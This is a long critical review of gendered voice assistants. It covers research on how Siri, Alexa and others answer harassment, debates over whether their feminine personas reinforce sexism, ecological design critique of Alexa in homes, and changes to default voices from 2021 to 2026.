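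The commercial assistants mostly avoided the issue by showing search results, saying they didn't understand or staying silent. They tended to go along with mild questions and disengage as the remarks grew more offensive. Siri, however, told the user off after a sexualised insult more often than it did anything else, despite its reputation for flirting. Either Apple had already changed some of its lines, or the annotators heard replies such as "There's no need for that" as rebukes, while Fessler had given more weight to the replies about blushing. How a reply is classified depends on the listener. The annotators agreed well but far from perfectly (0.66 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and both were Western women of similar age.

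A year later, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked the public which replies were appropriate. They expanded the prompts to 109 and collected 2,441 replies in July and August 2018. They then recruited 472 people online to rate the replies, defining "appropriate" as acceptable in a workplace, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

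| Strategy | Example of a reply | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 |
| No answer | Silence | 0.445 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime" (after "Talk dirty to me") | 0.429 |
| Not knowing | "I don't understand" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 |
| Playing along | "That's right, I am a woman bot." | 0.408 |
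| Flirting | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | An obscene insult | 0.341 |

The commercial assistants rarely used the best-rated strategy, polite refusal. Cortana used it 17 per cent of the time and Alexa 2 per cent. Alley, a small chatbot for language learners, used it 31 per cent of the time and had the highest rating of any system.

Raters over 45 ranked jokes last, while younger raters rather liked them. Men's and women's ratings differed little, but the comparisons by age and gender included only 190 raters, 60 of them women. Ratings also depended on the remark, and after a sexual demand, raters scored an evasive reply highest. Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that assistants should adapt their answers to the user and to the severity of the abuse. An assistant would have to guess a user's age to adapt to it, which would create other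 problems.

The best and worst strategies differ by 0.14, less than the ordinary spread of ratings within any one strategy, so the ranking is less decisive than it looks. The method also put flirtatious replies at a disadvantage. To exclude careless raters, the researchers removed anyone who mostly gave high marks to the sexual chatbots' replies, which would also have removed people who sincerely saw nothing wrong with a flirtatious machine.

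The bigger gap, which Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge, is that onlookers judged which replies were proper, and nobody measured which replies make a harasser stop. Earlier studies that they cite had mixed results on telling people off. It failed with students who abused a teaching program but worked against hate speech on Twitter. *ConvAbuse* (2021) presents a collection of abusive remarks to chatbots, more than half of them sexist or sexually harassing. It calls the research on reply strategies inconclusive because that research had not used live systems and real users.

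### Whether it spills over to women

West and colleagues' warning depends mainly on the idea that people carry over how they treat a female-voiced machine to how they treat women. Few researchers have tried anything close to a direct test, which would randomly assign people to a male or female assistant, let them order it about, and then observe how they treat men and women.

In the second experiment of *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023), 637 people played a game in which they looked for a winning card among 35. In each of ten rounds, they could pay to search themselves or let a virtual assistant search for free. The assistant was called Jennifer, Charles or "Virtual Assistant", and it found the card either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. For the next ten rounds, the players chose from four equally good human assistants called Mary,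 Elizabeth, Thomas and Richard.

More than 60 per cent chose a woman, whichever virtual assistant they had met. The researchers found limited spill-over, mainly among women who had played with the unreliable Charles and were then less likely to choose a human man, and none among male players. This bears on the report's claim about mistakes, since an incompetent Jennifer did not noticeably put people off choosing Mary or Elizabeth.

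There are good reasons not to treat this as a refutation. The players dealt with a name on a screen for a few minutes, heard no voice, and had no chance to insult anybody. Choosing a woman as an assistant may itself reflect the stereotype that worries West and colleagues, in which case a preference of over 60 per cent would not count against their concern. With about a hundred people in each group, the experiment would also probably have missed a difference of less than 15 or 20 percentage points between any two groups.

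Yang and colleagues' first experiment suggests the opposite. It ended with a test of how quickly people link women or men with pleasant words. Among those who played with a female-named assistant, using the reliable version first made people 46 percentage points more likely to link women with pleasant words than using the unreliable version first. With a male-named assistant, using the reliable version first made people 47 points more likely to link men with pleasant words. Shifts of that size after a short card game are hard to believe, and the players' choices in the second experiment barely reflected them.

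Other experiments show that a machine's gender brings stereotypes to mind, which is only the first half of the spill-over. In five studies with 10,781 participants, Martin and Mason (2022) found that giving a technology a gender increases gender stereotyping and makes people more attached to the product. Reese (2023) reports that Martin thinks the UN's warning is probably right, but the stereotyping Martin describes there is of the "gendered objects" themselves. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) reports two experiments, with 140 and 397 people, that used male, female and ambiguous voices. The results were mixed, with signs of a small effect of the voice but none of the topic of conversation.

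How people treat assistants may also depend more on the people than on the voice. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment with a mock smart speaker in which men interrupted the assistant more often than women did, whether it sounded feminine, masculine or ambiguous. If men already have a habit of interrupting, changing the voice will not remove it, though years of interrupting Alexa could still strengthen it.

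There is good evidence that people stereotype gendered machines, but only thin evidence that they then treat women worse. In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) review the debate and reach much the same judgement. They compare it with the long argument over violent video games, in which researchers have largely backed away from early claims of harm. The analogy settles little, because Cercas Curry and Rieser used it in 2018 to support the opposite conclusion, citing the American Psychological Association on games and aggression.

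### Whether insulting a machine harms anybody

Siri has no feelings for insults to hurt. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* reports that some people in Korean online forums called it a "crime without a victim" when users of Luda, a Korean chatbot with a female persona, got it to answer sexual requests as an obedient "sex slave". Lima and Morisseau argue more cautiously that many insults may be play or a harmless way of letting off steam. Amazon's European shops offer free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner. Early research on chatbots found that users abused them more than people abuse each other, apparently because they knew their words did no damage.

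There is some evidence of how common such abuse is, although Lima and Morisseau say nobody can tell because the companies keep their recordings private. The 4 per cent in the Heriot-Watt study came from hundreds of thousands of conversations with real customers, and the Brazilian bank Bradesco counted 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its feminised chatbot in one year, according to Live Science. Neither figure measures what users meant, however, and people who chat with an experimental bot for fun probably behave differently from people setting a kitchen timer.

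One reply to the objection is that other people often hear the insult too, as Lima and Morisseau accept. People in the room will take a sexist insult to Alexa as a remark about women, and psychologists have found that sexist jokes make men who are already hostile to women more willing to defend the existing order between the sexes. Bardzell's ecological view leads to the same conclusion because it includes a design's effects on everyone around it.

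Apple chose to have Siri answer "bitch" with a line about blushing, and put that reply on hundreds of millions of phones. Critics can also object to that choice itself, as they could to the same line in an advertisement, without proving that anyone behaved worse after hearing it. This seems the better basis for the 2017 criticism. Users lose nothing of value when a flirtatious line is deleted, so weak evidence of harm is enough to justify deleting it. More restrictive demands, such as rules on which voices companies may sell, are justified only if the assistants do make people behave worse.

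Lima and Morisseau are most persuasive on the remedies, some of which go well beyond a flat refusal. In 2022 Unilever's soap brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer sexist insults with insults, the strategy that the raters of 2019 had put last. In March 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid offered an add-on that explained to abusive users why their words were sexist and gave figures on the harm. The idea had already appeared as a provocation, in the form of a fictional assistant that objects to harassment. Lima and Morisseau expect real products of this kind to backfire, because people who feel controlled tend to do the forbidden thing more. They also think that equating Alexa with a harassed woman belittles what women go through, and that a feminist chatbot gives a company cheap publicity while women on its staff still face sexism.

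The prediction of a backlash is plausible but rests mostly on general psychology and on a study of how Chinese students reacted to positive portrayals of gender. Lima and Morisseau instead propose a neutral reply, such as "This could be misinterpreted". They reason that an AI can calm an argument because it has no opinions, but they also say that an assistant's replies express its programmers' choices, and these two views are hard to reconcile. To a user who has just called Alexa a bitch, that reply would also sound much like the evasions Fessler complained about. The plain "no" that West and colleagues recommend avoids both lecturing and evasion.

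### Replies from language models

The data-trained systems in the Heriot-Watt studies give some idea of what can go wrong when an assistant generates its answers, as Gemini does. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own model on Reddit exchanges after filtering out the profanity, expecting this to produce more suitable replies. In 2019, 44 per cent of its answers to harassment could pass as flirting, though none needed a rude word. Asked about the size of its breasts, the model answered "How about you ask me?" A harmless phrase can become flirtatious because of the remark it answers, so removing profanity from the training data does not prevent such replies.

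Current models are much better at following a conversation, and companies train them to refuse some requests, so the 44 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how Gemini behaves. Filters still have problems, however. A filter that checks only the reply will miss the context that makes it suggestive, and one that looks for forbidden words in the user's remark will miss subtler abuse. *ConvAbuse* identified the second weakness in most of the products of 2021.

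Cercas Curry and Rieser also warned in 2018 that developers judged chatbots by customer satisfaction, and that a system trained on satisfaction may learn to agree with customers even when they are factually or morally wrong. The warning is still relevant because companies now routinely use people's ratings to train language models. The onlookers who rated replies in 2019 preferred a polite refusal, but a man who enjoys harassing the assistant might rate a joking reply higher. How a model answers harassment could therefore depend on whether the company trains it on ratings from outsiders or from users.

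Repeating Fessler's test on such a product would take far more work. Suppose a model gives a flirtatious answer to a certain insult 2 per cent of the time. A tester who tries the insult eight times, as often as Fessler told Siri it was hot, has an 85 per cent chance of never hearing that answer. She would need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of hearing it. She would also have to test whole conversations, since a model that refuses the first request may comply with the tenth. The companies already hold records of millions of real exchanges, and in 2025 Lima and Morisseau were still asking them to give researchers access.

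## Alexa in the home, and the people around it

Research on Siri's replies deals with one user, one remark and one answer. An Alexa speaker usually sits in a kitchen or living room, where it answers whoever speaks to it and everyone nearby can hear. Ecology is the most relevant of Bardzell's six qualities here, because it covers the whole household and not just the person who bought the speaker.

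Bardzell took the idea of ecology from material ecology, the theory that an object gets its meaning from its relations with the objects around it. She added that the things people make "reflexively design us", shaping the people who live with them. She wanted designers to consider everyone affected throughout the design process, so ecology applies to how they work as well as to what they make. The designer of a smart speaker would have to consider who else lives in the home when choosing whom to interview, deciding who may open the recordings, and testing the product on people who never wanted it.

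### The Hoosier cabinet

Bardzell's worked example is the Hoosier cabinet, a kitchen cupboard popular in the United States in the early twentieth century. It had a pull-out worktop, a flour bin with a sifter, and fixed places for utensils and pots. Servants were leaving private houses for factory jobs, so well-to-do families had to take on the chores themselves. The makers intended the cabinet to save the housewife enough effort to make up for the missing servant, and it did save labour. Advertisements promised that it "makes kitchen work a joy". One slogan, above a picture of a woman at her cabinet, was "The best servant in your house".

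Bardzell compared the kitchen before and after the cabinet arrived and asked how the housewife's place in it had changed, whereas a usability test would have considered only the effort saved. The woman who had once directed a servant now did the servant's work. Because the cabinet equipped her to do it alone, it identified her with housework more completely than before. Bardzell reads the slogan as an unintended description of the housewife.

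These families would have lost their servants with or without the cabinet, so the fair comparison is with a housewife who had neither servant nor cabinet, and she was probably worse off. Bardzell gives no figures for hours of housework, and the slogan literally describes a cupboard. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that the cabinet made it easier for families to respond to the shortage of servants by leaving the wife to work alone in a well-equipped kitchen, when husbands could have shared the work. Bardzell also doesn't consider what happened to the servant after she left for the factory. If the pay and hours there were better, she may have gained more than the mistress lost.

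### The work that Alexa takes over

The same questions apply to Alexa, starting with whose work it does. By mid-2022 it had more than 100,000 "skills", Amazon's word for add-on apps, according to *Reverse Engineering the Gendered Design of Amazon's Alexa* (Fan, 2023). It can start a vacuum cleaner or coffee maker if the appliance is connected, but it mostly does things like keeping lists and remembering appointments, which a secretary or the most organised person in a family does for everyone else.

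Employers had treated this kind of work as women's long before computers could talk. In *Alexa and the Intersectional Interface*, Munn describes Alexander Graham Bell's telephone exchange in Boston, which employed rowdy young men as operators in 1878. Bell hired 18-year-old Emma Nutt for her "soothing and cultured voice", and within six months every operator there was a woman. By 1905 a trade journal was describing the operator's gentle voice as something girls were born with.

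*Technology becomes her* (Hester, 2017) describes 1960s advertisements for office machines. In one from 1962, an executive presents roses to his telephone answering set, under the words "He's in love with his Electronic Secretary". Another, from 1967, points out that an optical reader, unlike the pregnant woman in the picture, can't take maternity leave. Microsoft interviewed human personal assistants when it developed Cortana. The people whose manner these products imitate therefore had some part in the design of one of them, though an interview alone doesn't give them a say in the result.

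In a 1987 Apple promotional film set in 2009, a professor uses a "Knowledge Navigator", software with a man's voice and face and a bow tie. It finds research for him and screens calls from his mother, who keeps ringing about a surprise birthday party. Hester notices that the software and the mother are doing much the same job, but her reminders count as nagging while the software's count as useful.

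Alexa takes over only part of this work. Hester says that people can delegate some of it to their devices "under our supervision and with our input", and somebody in the household has to supply that input. As with the cabinet, the person who used to organise the family now plausibly organises Alexa as well, but the critics in this debate have worked mainly from advertisements, reviews, interviews and code. To test this, researchers would have to record who does the remembering and planning in a home before the speaker arrives and again a year later.

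The idea that Alexa shapes its users has better support. Munn points out that the device had no on-screen menu, so people had to memorise phrases that worked, many of which contained brand names, as in "Alexa, ask Campbell's Kitchen for a recipe". People could also be affected without being customers or even being in the same city. Munn retells the story of a girl in Dallas who asked Alexa to play dolls with her and get her a doll's house, and received one costing $170. When a television station reported this, the presenters' words caused dozens of speakers in viewers' homes to try to order the doll's house too.

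### One account and three people

*Sonic Technologies of a Queer Breakup* (Kinnee, Rosner and Desjardins, 2022) studies a kind of household that Alexa's designers seem not to have had in mind. Its subject is the first author, Brian Kinnee, a nonbinary doctoral student at the University of Washington who had two partners. The partners, called Warlock and Michael in the paper, knew about each other but never met. Kinnee mostly spent weekdays with one and weekends with the other, and each home had an Echo Dot, Amazon's small speaker, on Kinnee's account. The inquiry began when Alexa confused the partners' voices and called each by the other's name. It once asked Michael, "You're Warlock, right?"

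Michael and Kinnee broke up in May 2021. The researchers collected nine months of records and focused on roughly the three weeks after the breakup. They read the transcripts together, then listened to the recordings and remixed them, which helped them notice sounds they had missed.

Amazon's account system gave Kinnee power over the other two. Only Kinnee could open the app that held the settings and the history of what everyone had said. Alexa sometimes told Warlock or Michael to look something up in the app, and if they wanted to check a recording they had to ask Kinnee. Kinnee didn't want to be the gatekeeper but found no way for the three of them to share the account. Warlock and Michael had agreed to the study, but the same arrangement would let a jealous husband read through his wife's requests.

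The speakers also recorded background sound that the transcripts left out. Clips of ordinary requests included the sound of dishwashers and kettles, and other people talking. In one, a newsreader was reporting on a local LGBTQ+ bar that had burned down, possibly through arson. A visitor whose voice was on a recording would therefore not have appeared in the written history.

At the end of the summer Kinnee plugged the speaker back in, and at nine in the evening it announced "take my PrEP" to the room. Kinnee had set the reminder for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, during the relationship with Michael and had since stopped taking the drug. Warlock already knew about it, but a guest would have learned something about Kinnee's sex life, and a more forgetful person might have taken a medicine they no longer needed.

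One person's experience can't show that Alexa confuses queer partners more often than other people. Kinnee suspects that a man's and a woman's voices would have been easier to tell apart, but also that the software may have had too few samples. Two sisters who share a flat might have the same trouble. The findings about the account are more reliable because its rules don't depend on who is using it.

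Some of the results went against the researchers' expectations. When Kinnee told Alexa about the breakup, it suggested talking to a friend, listening to music or taking a walk. The advice was generic and assumed that Kinnee could hear and walk, but Kinnee followed it and felt better. Kinnee and colleagues also question whether Alexa should be trained on more queer speakers to stop it confusing voices. Amazon would have to collect more recordings from queer people's homes, and it isn't clear that those people want Alexa to understand them better if that is the condition.

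### Wife or servant

Critics who consider more than the voice mostly agree that Amazon profits from Alexa's persona. They disagree about what kind of woman the persona imitates, and therefore about what is wrong with it.

Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, two Australian researchers, see Alexa as a wife. Their 2020 book *The Smart Wife* uses that name for AI, connected devices and robots that do the domestic jobs that traditionally fell to wives. In the DW interview *Do Siri and Alexa need a feminist reboot?* (2020), Strengers calls the feminine persona a deliberate commercial strategy for getting people to accept the devices. Kennedy adds that a male or genderless voice would not fix the main problem, which is the kind of work the devices do and how little people value those who have always done it. She also thinks the makers still picture the home as a heterosexual couple with children,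 which fits Kinnee's experience.

In *The Smart Wife*, Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy propose a "feminist reboot" of voice assistants. Companies would change the assistants' personalities, and journalists would stop blaming the feminine device for its maker's failings. Film-makers would invent other kinds of helper, since engineers take ideas from science fiction. A verification scheme would tell buyers whom a product suits, for example whether it can assist everybody in the house or mainly a white man. A company could act on the verification scheme next year, but Amazon's designers can't change how films portray helpers.

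In *Voice assistants*, an extract from the book, Kennedy and Strengers also take ecology in its environmental sense. They draw on *Anatomy of an AI System*, in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler traced a single Echo from the mining of its materials through factory labour to electronic waste. Kennedy and Strengers think Alexa's soothing voice hides all this from the customer. But they also tell Alexa to "develop some ethics" and to go home, in a running joke that compares the smart wife to the Borg of *Star Trek*. The joke blames the feminine device, a habit Strengers criticises in the interview, and it shows how hard it is to write about the persona without playing along with it.

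Heather Suzanne Woods, a communication scholar at Kansas State University, is mainly concerned with surveillance. *Hey Siri, I Think I Love You* (Communication Currents, 2018) summarises her argument that Apple and Amazon want data from the most private parts of people's lives, which people are nervous about giving. In her account, a persona modelled on the caretaker, mother and wife makes the listening device seem caring, so people relax and disclose more. Her evidence comes from reviews, advertisements, guidebooks and executives' statements, and includes a customer who called Alexa "a nearly perfect spouse".

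Her material shows how people talk about the assistants, but it can't show that they tell a woman's voice more than they would tell a man's, which the argument needs. Several experiments offer some indirect support. People in them found feminised machines warmer than masculine ones, and masculine ones more capable of acting for themselves. A device that seems unable to act on its own may also seem unlikely to spy. The persona doesn't soothe everybody, though. In *Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, Atalaia and Gunderson (2025) write about Alexa as a source of horror and trace people's anxieties about how much it senses and who is really in control. An experiment could settle much of this by giving people identical speakers with different voices and counting how often they switch off the microphone.

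Phan, in *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness* (2019), rejects the comparison of Alexa to a wife. Phan uses commercials, customer reviews and technology journalism to argue that Amazon modelled the Echo on an idealised domestic servant, and that its owners relate to it as masters related to servants in American homes of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But Alexa sounds like an educated white woman who grew up speaking English. Phan argues that this removes the actual history of domestic service, and that customers enjoy having a servant without being reminded of who the servants were.

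Earlier household devices had hidden servants too. CASTAC (2019), a blog by anthropologists of science and technology, discusses the dumbwaiter, which brought food to the table while keeping the people who sent it, some of them enslaved, out of sight. "Dumb" meant silent, and diners valued the device partly because a servant in the room could repeat what she had heard. Alexa brings a listener back into the room, which leads to Phan's most useful point. The image of master and servant suggests that the customer is in charge, and this makes it harder for customers to see that the company receiving the recordings has a good deal of power over them.

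Someone who sees Alexa as a wife will ask how couples divide the work at home. If Phan is right that Alexa is more like a servant, it also matters who did paid work in other people's homes, and a company could make couples perfectly equal without addressing that history. Bardzell's cabinet belongs to both histories, because the housewife took over work that a servant had left, but only Phan's account includes the servant.

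Hester is the most hopeful of these critics. She argues that people have long treated caring as part of women's nature, so that it hardly looked like work. Siri reminds people of birthdays because somebody programmed it to, which makes it easier to see that the same behaviour in women takes effort and skill. Jobs that machines do may also lose some of their stigma, so that more men will take them on. Hester calls this an "extremely partial victory", since the work gains respect only by losing its connection with women. The laboratory evidence is also discouraging, since people in Nass's experiments stereotyped a machine even though they knew it was one.

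### What Fan found in the skills

Fan wanted to examine Alexa's code, but Amazon keeps it secret. In mid-2022, Fan instead spoke to Alexa, recorded its answers, and compared them with the sample code Amazon publishes for outside developers.

The most striking examples were skills written by outside developers. A skill called "My Wife" promised husbands the answers they had always wanted. Fan asked it for permission to cheat and heard "I want you to have everything you want, so yes you can". "Happy Wife" advised men to give their wives "money to play with", and had 11,783 customer reviews, many of the recent ones complaining of sexism. Amazon had certified both, under rules that prohibit derogatory comments about any group. Users hear these skills through the same speaker as Alexa's own replies, but Amazon's 2017 rewrite of those replies did not change the skills, and a critic who checked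 only the lines written at Amazon would have missed them.

Fan also looked at the templates that guide developers. One sample skill, which suggests careers, lists only four synonyms for "people": men, women, kids and humans. The program will not recognise any other word, so a developer who reuses the sample passes on its assumptions about what kinds of people exist.

Other findings are weaker. Alexa often answered "You're pretty" with thanks and a cartoon dog, but never showed the dog in response to "You're handsome." Fan infers that the designers gave more attention to compliments that women usually receive, but this rests on one pair of words. Alexa treated insults aimed at men and at women equally, responding to both with an error sound and then silence.

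Male gamers use "Make me a sandwich" as a taunt against women, and Alexa answered it with "Ok, you're a sandwich". If the user put "sudo" in front, Alexa complied, which Fan reads as a reward for men who are clever enough to make a woman obey. But "sudo" is also the command that gives Unix users an administrator's powers, and the line is an old programmers' joke, so its author may have been thinking only of computers. The joke does sound different in a woman's voice. Fan is less persuasive about an unofficial program that made Alexa order a sandwich from the Jimmy John's chain. Fan argues that the program strips Alexa of its identity by leaving it a single answer, but a program for ordering lunch needs only one. An ecological critic might have asked instead about the Jimmy John's worker who made the sandwich.

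Fan concludes that the code is only a partial explanation and that the real mistake was making the machines sound female. Kennedy says almost the opposite, that a different voice would not affect the main problem. Each is right about some of the evidence. Few people would have wanted a skill called "My Wife" without a feminine Alexa, but a man's voice would still have announced Kinnee's medicine.

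### Manners towards a machine

In *Siri, Stereotypes, and the Mechanics of Sexism*, the philosopher Elder (2022) gives a reason to care how people speak to Alexa that doesn't depend on whether they go on to treat women worse. Elder doubts that anyone can show such an effect, because users and design teams were sexist before Alexa arrived, and it may only reveal that sexism.

Elder turns instead to the Confucian idea of *li*, which covers both solemn ritual and everyday manners. Manners give people a way of showing respect that others will recognise. They also train character, because following a form that doesn't come naturally makes a person interrupt selfish habits and think about the other person. On this view, a "frictionless" assistant lets people keep the habits they already have, including ordering women about, so Elder wants designers to build in some friction.

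The best example is a Brooklyn couple Elder takes from a Wired article. Greg Morril used to scream at Alexa when it made mistakes, such as giving him the weather in Calgary. His wife, Catesby Holmes, knew that it had no feelings, but she felt the same anxiety as when real people shout at each other, and asked him to stop. Morril came to agree, partly because yelling at the machine felt no different to him from yelling at a person. His shouting harmed Holmes, even though she wasn't the one talking to Alexa. A critic applying the concept of ecology would also notice the effect on her, but Elder's account better explains why the shouting was wrong.

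An obvious objection is that good manners have often required women to defer to men. Elder responds that manners exist to express mutual respect, and that we can criticise a society's actual manners by that standard. Rudeness also falls mostly on people with little power. The philosopher Amy Olberding has found that people are politer to her as a professor than they were when she cleaned hotel rooms.

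Elder disagrees with most critics about what companies should do. A flat "I don't understand" is not enough, because in experiments by Qin Zhu and colleagues, people took a moral issue less seriously when a robot ignored it. Removing the default voice may just shift responsibility to customers, much as terms of service do when people click through them. Elder suggests that we may need machines that call out users' bad manners.

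Elder's argument depends more on evidence about effects than Elder hopes, because it claims that manners form character and that smooth design makes sexism harder to resist. Elder's remedy, a speaker that corrects its users' manners, also fits badly with Kudina and Coeckelbergh's interviews, which Elder cites. The users they interviewed were often unsure when the device was recording and sometimes mocked it to feel less powerless, so having it correct their manners would give them more to resent.

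### Can an ecological critic be wrong?

An ecological analysis turns up problems that a critic of the voice would miss. If Amazon had given every Alexa a man's voice, the jokes about wives would have made less sense and Morril might have used different insults. Kinnee would still have controlled the app, the microphones would still have picked up the guests, and the Echo would have needed the same minerals. But these problems would also arise with a speaker that had no persona, which raises the question of what is specifically feminist about finding them. Woods and Phan reply that the persona keeps people from noticing these other problems. The whole critique depends on that claim, which nobody has properly tested.

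A bigger difficulty is that a critic who may count any effect on anyone can always find another harm. The method is only useful if it can produce a favourable judgement of a product, so the critic has to count gains as carefully as losses. *Alexa's Body* describes a commercial in which a woman makes her morning coffee, asks Alexa about the weather and goes out in a raincoat, and the viewer realises from her dog's harness that she is blind. This is Amazon's own advertising, but the benefit is real enough, since somebody who can't see a screen gains more from a talking speaker than most customers do. Kennedy and Strengers do not accept the smart wife as "a universally good idea", and the woman in the commercial is a reason to be equally careful about rejecting it. Her case is an argument against getting rid of the product, but she doesn't need the speaker to sound like a wife, so it is hardly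 an argument against changing the persona.

The method can also reveal problems with a particular proposal, as it did when Kinnee and colleagues asked who would bear the burden of better recognition of queer voices. The test would be stricter if critics said in advance which result would change their minds. For example, Hester's argument suggests that men in homes with Alexa might take on more of the remembering and planning. If they did, Alexa would have done better than the Hoosier cabinet, even with a woman's voice.

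### What Alexa+ has changed

Çıtak (2026) reports in *Amazon launches new Alexa+ AI personality styles* that in January 2026 Amazon automatically upgraded most Prime members from the old Alexa to Alexa+, which runs on language models. By July, Alexa+ was open to everyone in the United States and Canada, at $19.99 a month or free with Prime, and in early access in eight other countries.

Amazon (2025), in an announcement updated in July 2026, still calls Alexa "she" throughout. The line "she's there when you need her, and disappears when you don't" is a very clear example of Phan's invisible servant, an old ideal of service.

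Alexa+ may take over more of the work than the old Alexa did. In Amazon's example, it finds somebody to mend the oven, arranges the repair and reports back, and the customer has "no need to supervise or intervene". If this works reliably, it removes a chore that Hester thought people could only partly delegate. In other examples, a parent still has to know the details and pass them on. Alexa+ can put early school closings in the calendar once a parent has forwarded the school's emails, and it can plan a dinner if someone has told it that the daughter is vegetarian and the partner can't eat gluten. Information about the daughter and the partner then ends up in Amazon's records through somebody else's conversation.

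Customers can also change Alexa's personality. In February 2026 Amazon added three styles, Brief, Chill and Sweet (Android Authority, *You can now set Alexa Plus to get right to the point*, 2026), and it later added Sassy. According to Amazon, the styles differ along five dimensions, including formality, directness and humour, and customers can combine them with any of eight voices. This partly addresses the complaint about a single obliging woman, but the original personality remains the default, and the styles change Alexa's tone without changing what it does.

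Sassy is the nearest thing to the friction that Elder asked for. It is sarcastic, it swears with the words bleeped out, and it isn't available when the children's mode is on. But Amazon introduces it with "you asked for it, and we're delivering it", so the back talk is one more service that the customer orders and can cancel at any time. The setting also applies to the device, not to the person talking to it, so if one member of a family picks Sassy for the kitchen, everybody in the kitchen gets it.

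## Apple's 2021 change to Siri's default voice

Apple (2021) announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and that people would choose one when they first set up a device. The change arrived in iOS 14.5, the iPhone software released on 26 April 2021, five years before Amazon let customers choose Alexa's manner. West and colleagues had recommended much the same in the UNESCO report two years earlier. Apple did not mention its critics and presented the change as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion.

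### Who got a choice

Testers had seen the new arrangement since 31 March. Apple added two English voices to the existing pair and labelled the four "Voice 1" to "Voice 4". The old labels were "English Female" and "English Male", according to Galaxus' *iOS 14.5 has arrived*. Gruber (2021), a technology writer, asked Apple about the order and learned that the company had mixed the old voices (1 and 4) with the new (2 and 3), in the same order on every device. Shuffling the list for each user would have been fairer, because users who don't listen to all four voices may well choose the first.

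Gruber found the numbered labels harder to remember than the old ones, but liked that they allowed for voices that are neither male nor female. Apple added a less gendered voice in 2022.

It is less clear how many people the change reached. Apple's announcement does not mention any language in which Siri kept a default voice, but The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* describes a change to American English, which had two male and two female voices. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 15, the next version, says that users cannot change the voice in some languages. In a language with only one voice, every user gets that voice. Apple's wording also covers only the first set-up, so people who updated a phone they already owned presumably kept the voice they had.

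Siri's old default voice was female in some countries but male in Britain. Gruber guessed that Apple had simply picked the best-sounding voice in each country. He may be right, but anyone judging which voice sounds best for an assistant already has some idea of what an assistant sounds like.

### Google's colours and Amazon's second voice

Google had started changing its Assistant's voices earlier. The Assistant launched in 2016 with a single voice, nicknamed Holly, and gained a male one in 2017, according to 9to5Google's *Google adds new Assistant voice option for nine languages* (2019). In 2018 Google added eight more voices and replaced the names "Voice I" and "Voice II" with the colours Red and Orange.

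In September 2019 Google brought a second voice to German, French, Japanese and six other languages or varieties of English. *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries* (Ward, 2019) explained that new users in those places got one of the two voices at random, with equal chances. By 2021 Google was doing the same for people setting up its Nest speakers. Beth Tsai, a policy director at Google, said the company did not formally call any voice male or female, but that people could think of red as "traditionally female sounding" and orange as traditionally male. Some users, perhaps those on phones, seem not to have been given a voice at random, because The Independent's *Apple stop using 'female' or 'male' voice by default* reported that Google was still choosing a female voice for people.

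Amazon made the smallest change, offering US customers a second Alexa voice from 15 July 2021. SlashGear's *How to switch to Amazon Alexa's new Echo voice* describes it as lower-pitched. The settings labelled the voices "Original" and "New", which presented the feminine voice as the real Alexa and the masculine one as an alternative. In February 2023, Amazon added a masculine-sounding voice in English and Hindi for customers in India.

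Amazon also introduced a new wake word, Ziggy, in July 2021. It is not the male voice's name, since Amazon's *Alexa, introduce me to Melissa and Shaq* says that it works with either the male or the female voice. The same announcement introduced the voice of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, which cost $4.99 and had its own wake word, "Hey Shaq." An earlier celebrity voice, the actor Samuel L. Jackson's, was the top-selling digital purchase on Amazon's site on the day it launched, which suggests that customers accept a man's voice on a smart speaker, at least when the man is famous.

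### What a new user finds in late 2026

| Assistant | Where users choose | Number of voices | How the company describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | At set-up, under the 2021 rule, and later in settings | 11 in American and British English, plus other accents and languages | By accent, with numbers instead of gender since 2021 |
| Alexa+ | In the app, or by asking | 8 | By gender and manner, as in "Feminine 2, relaxed" |
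| Gemini | In settings | 10 | By names such as Ursa and Orion |
| ChatGPT's voice mode | In settings | 9, plus extra voices in some languages | By names and temperament, as in "Cove", "Composed and direct" |

The total number of Siri voices comes from an August test version of iOS 27. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) counted seven American and four British voices. Mayo, in *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options*, counted eight American voices but gave a total of eleven, which matches MacRumors' count. Apple released the finished version on 14 September.

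Users can now also adjust Siri's pace and "expressivity", with five levels of each, which makes 275 combinations across the eleven voices. According to Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*, turning expressivity down makes a voice more robotic and neutral, and turning it up adds emotion and emphasis. In the August test version, the oldest iPhones that supported these settings were the 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air. People with cheaper or older phones can still change the voice, but they can't lower its expressivity to make it sound less eager to please.

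Alexa+ has four masculine and four feminine voices, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. On its help page *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*, Amazon tells customers who miss the original voice to select "Feminine 2, relaxed". Amazon is the only one of the four companies that states a voice's gender outright. Siri users have to listen to the voices to tell.

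The Gemini app's voices used to come with descriptions of mood and pitch, such as "Bright, Higher voice". Four of the ten were "deeper", three "higher" and three "mid-range", so the pitch labels conveyed much of what "male" and "female" would have. Google has since removed the descriptions and replaced two of the voices, according to 9to5Google's *New Gemini Live voices rolling out, Android widget gets Neural Expressive icons*. Make Tech Easier found four voices in the separate Google search app, and the default, Cosmo, was feminine.

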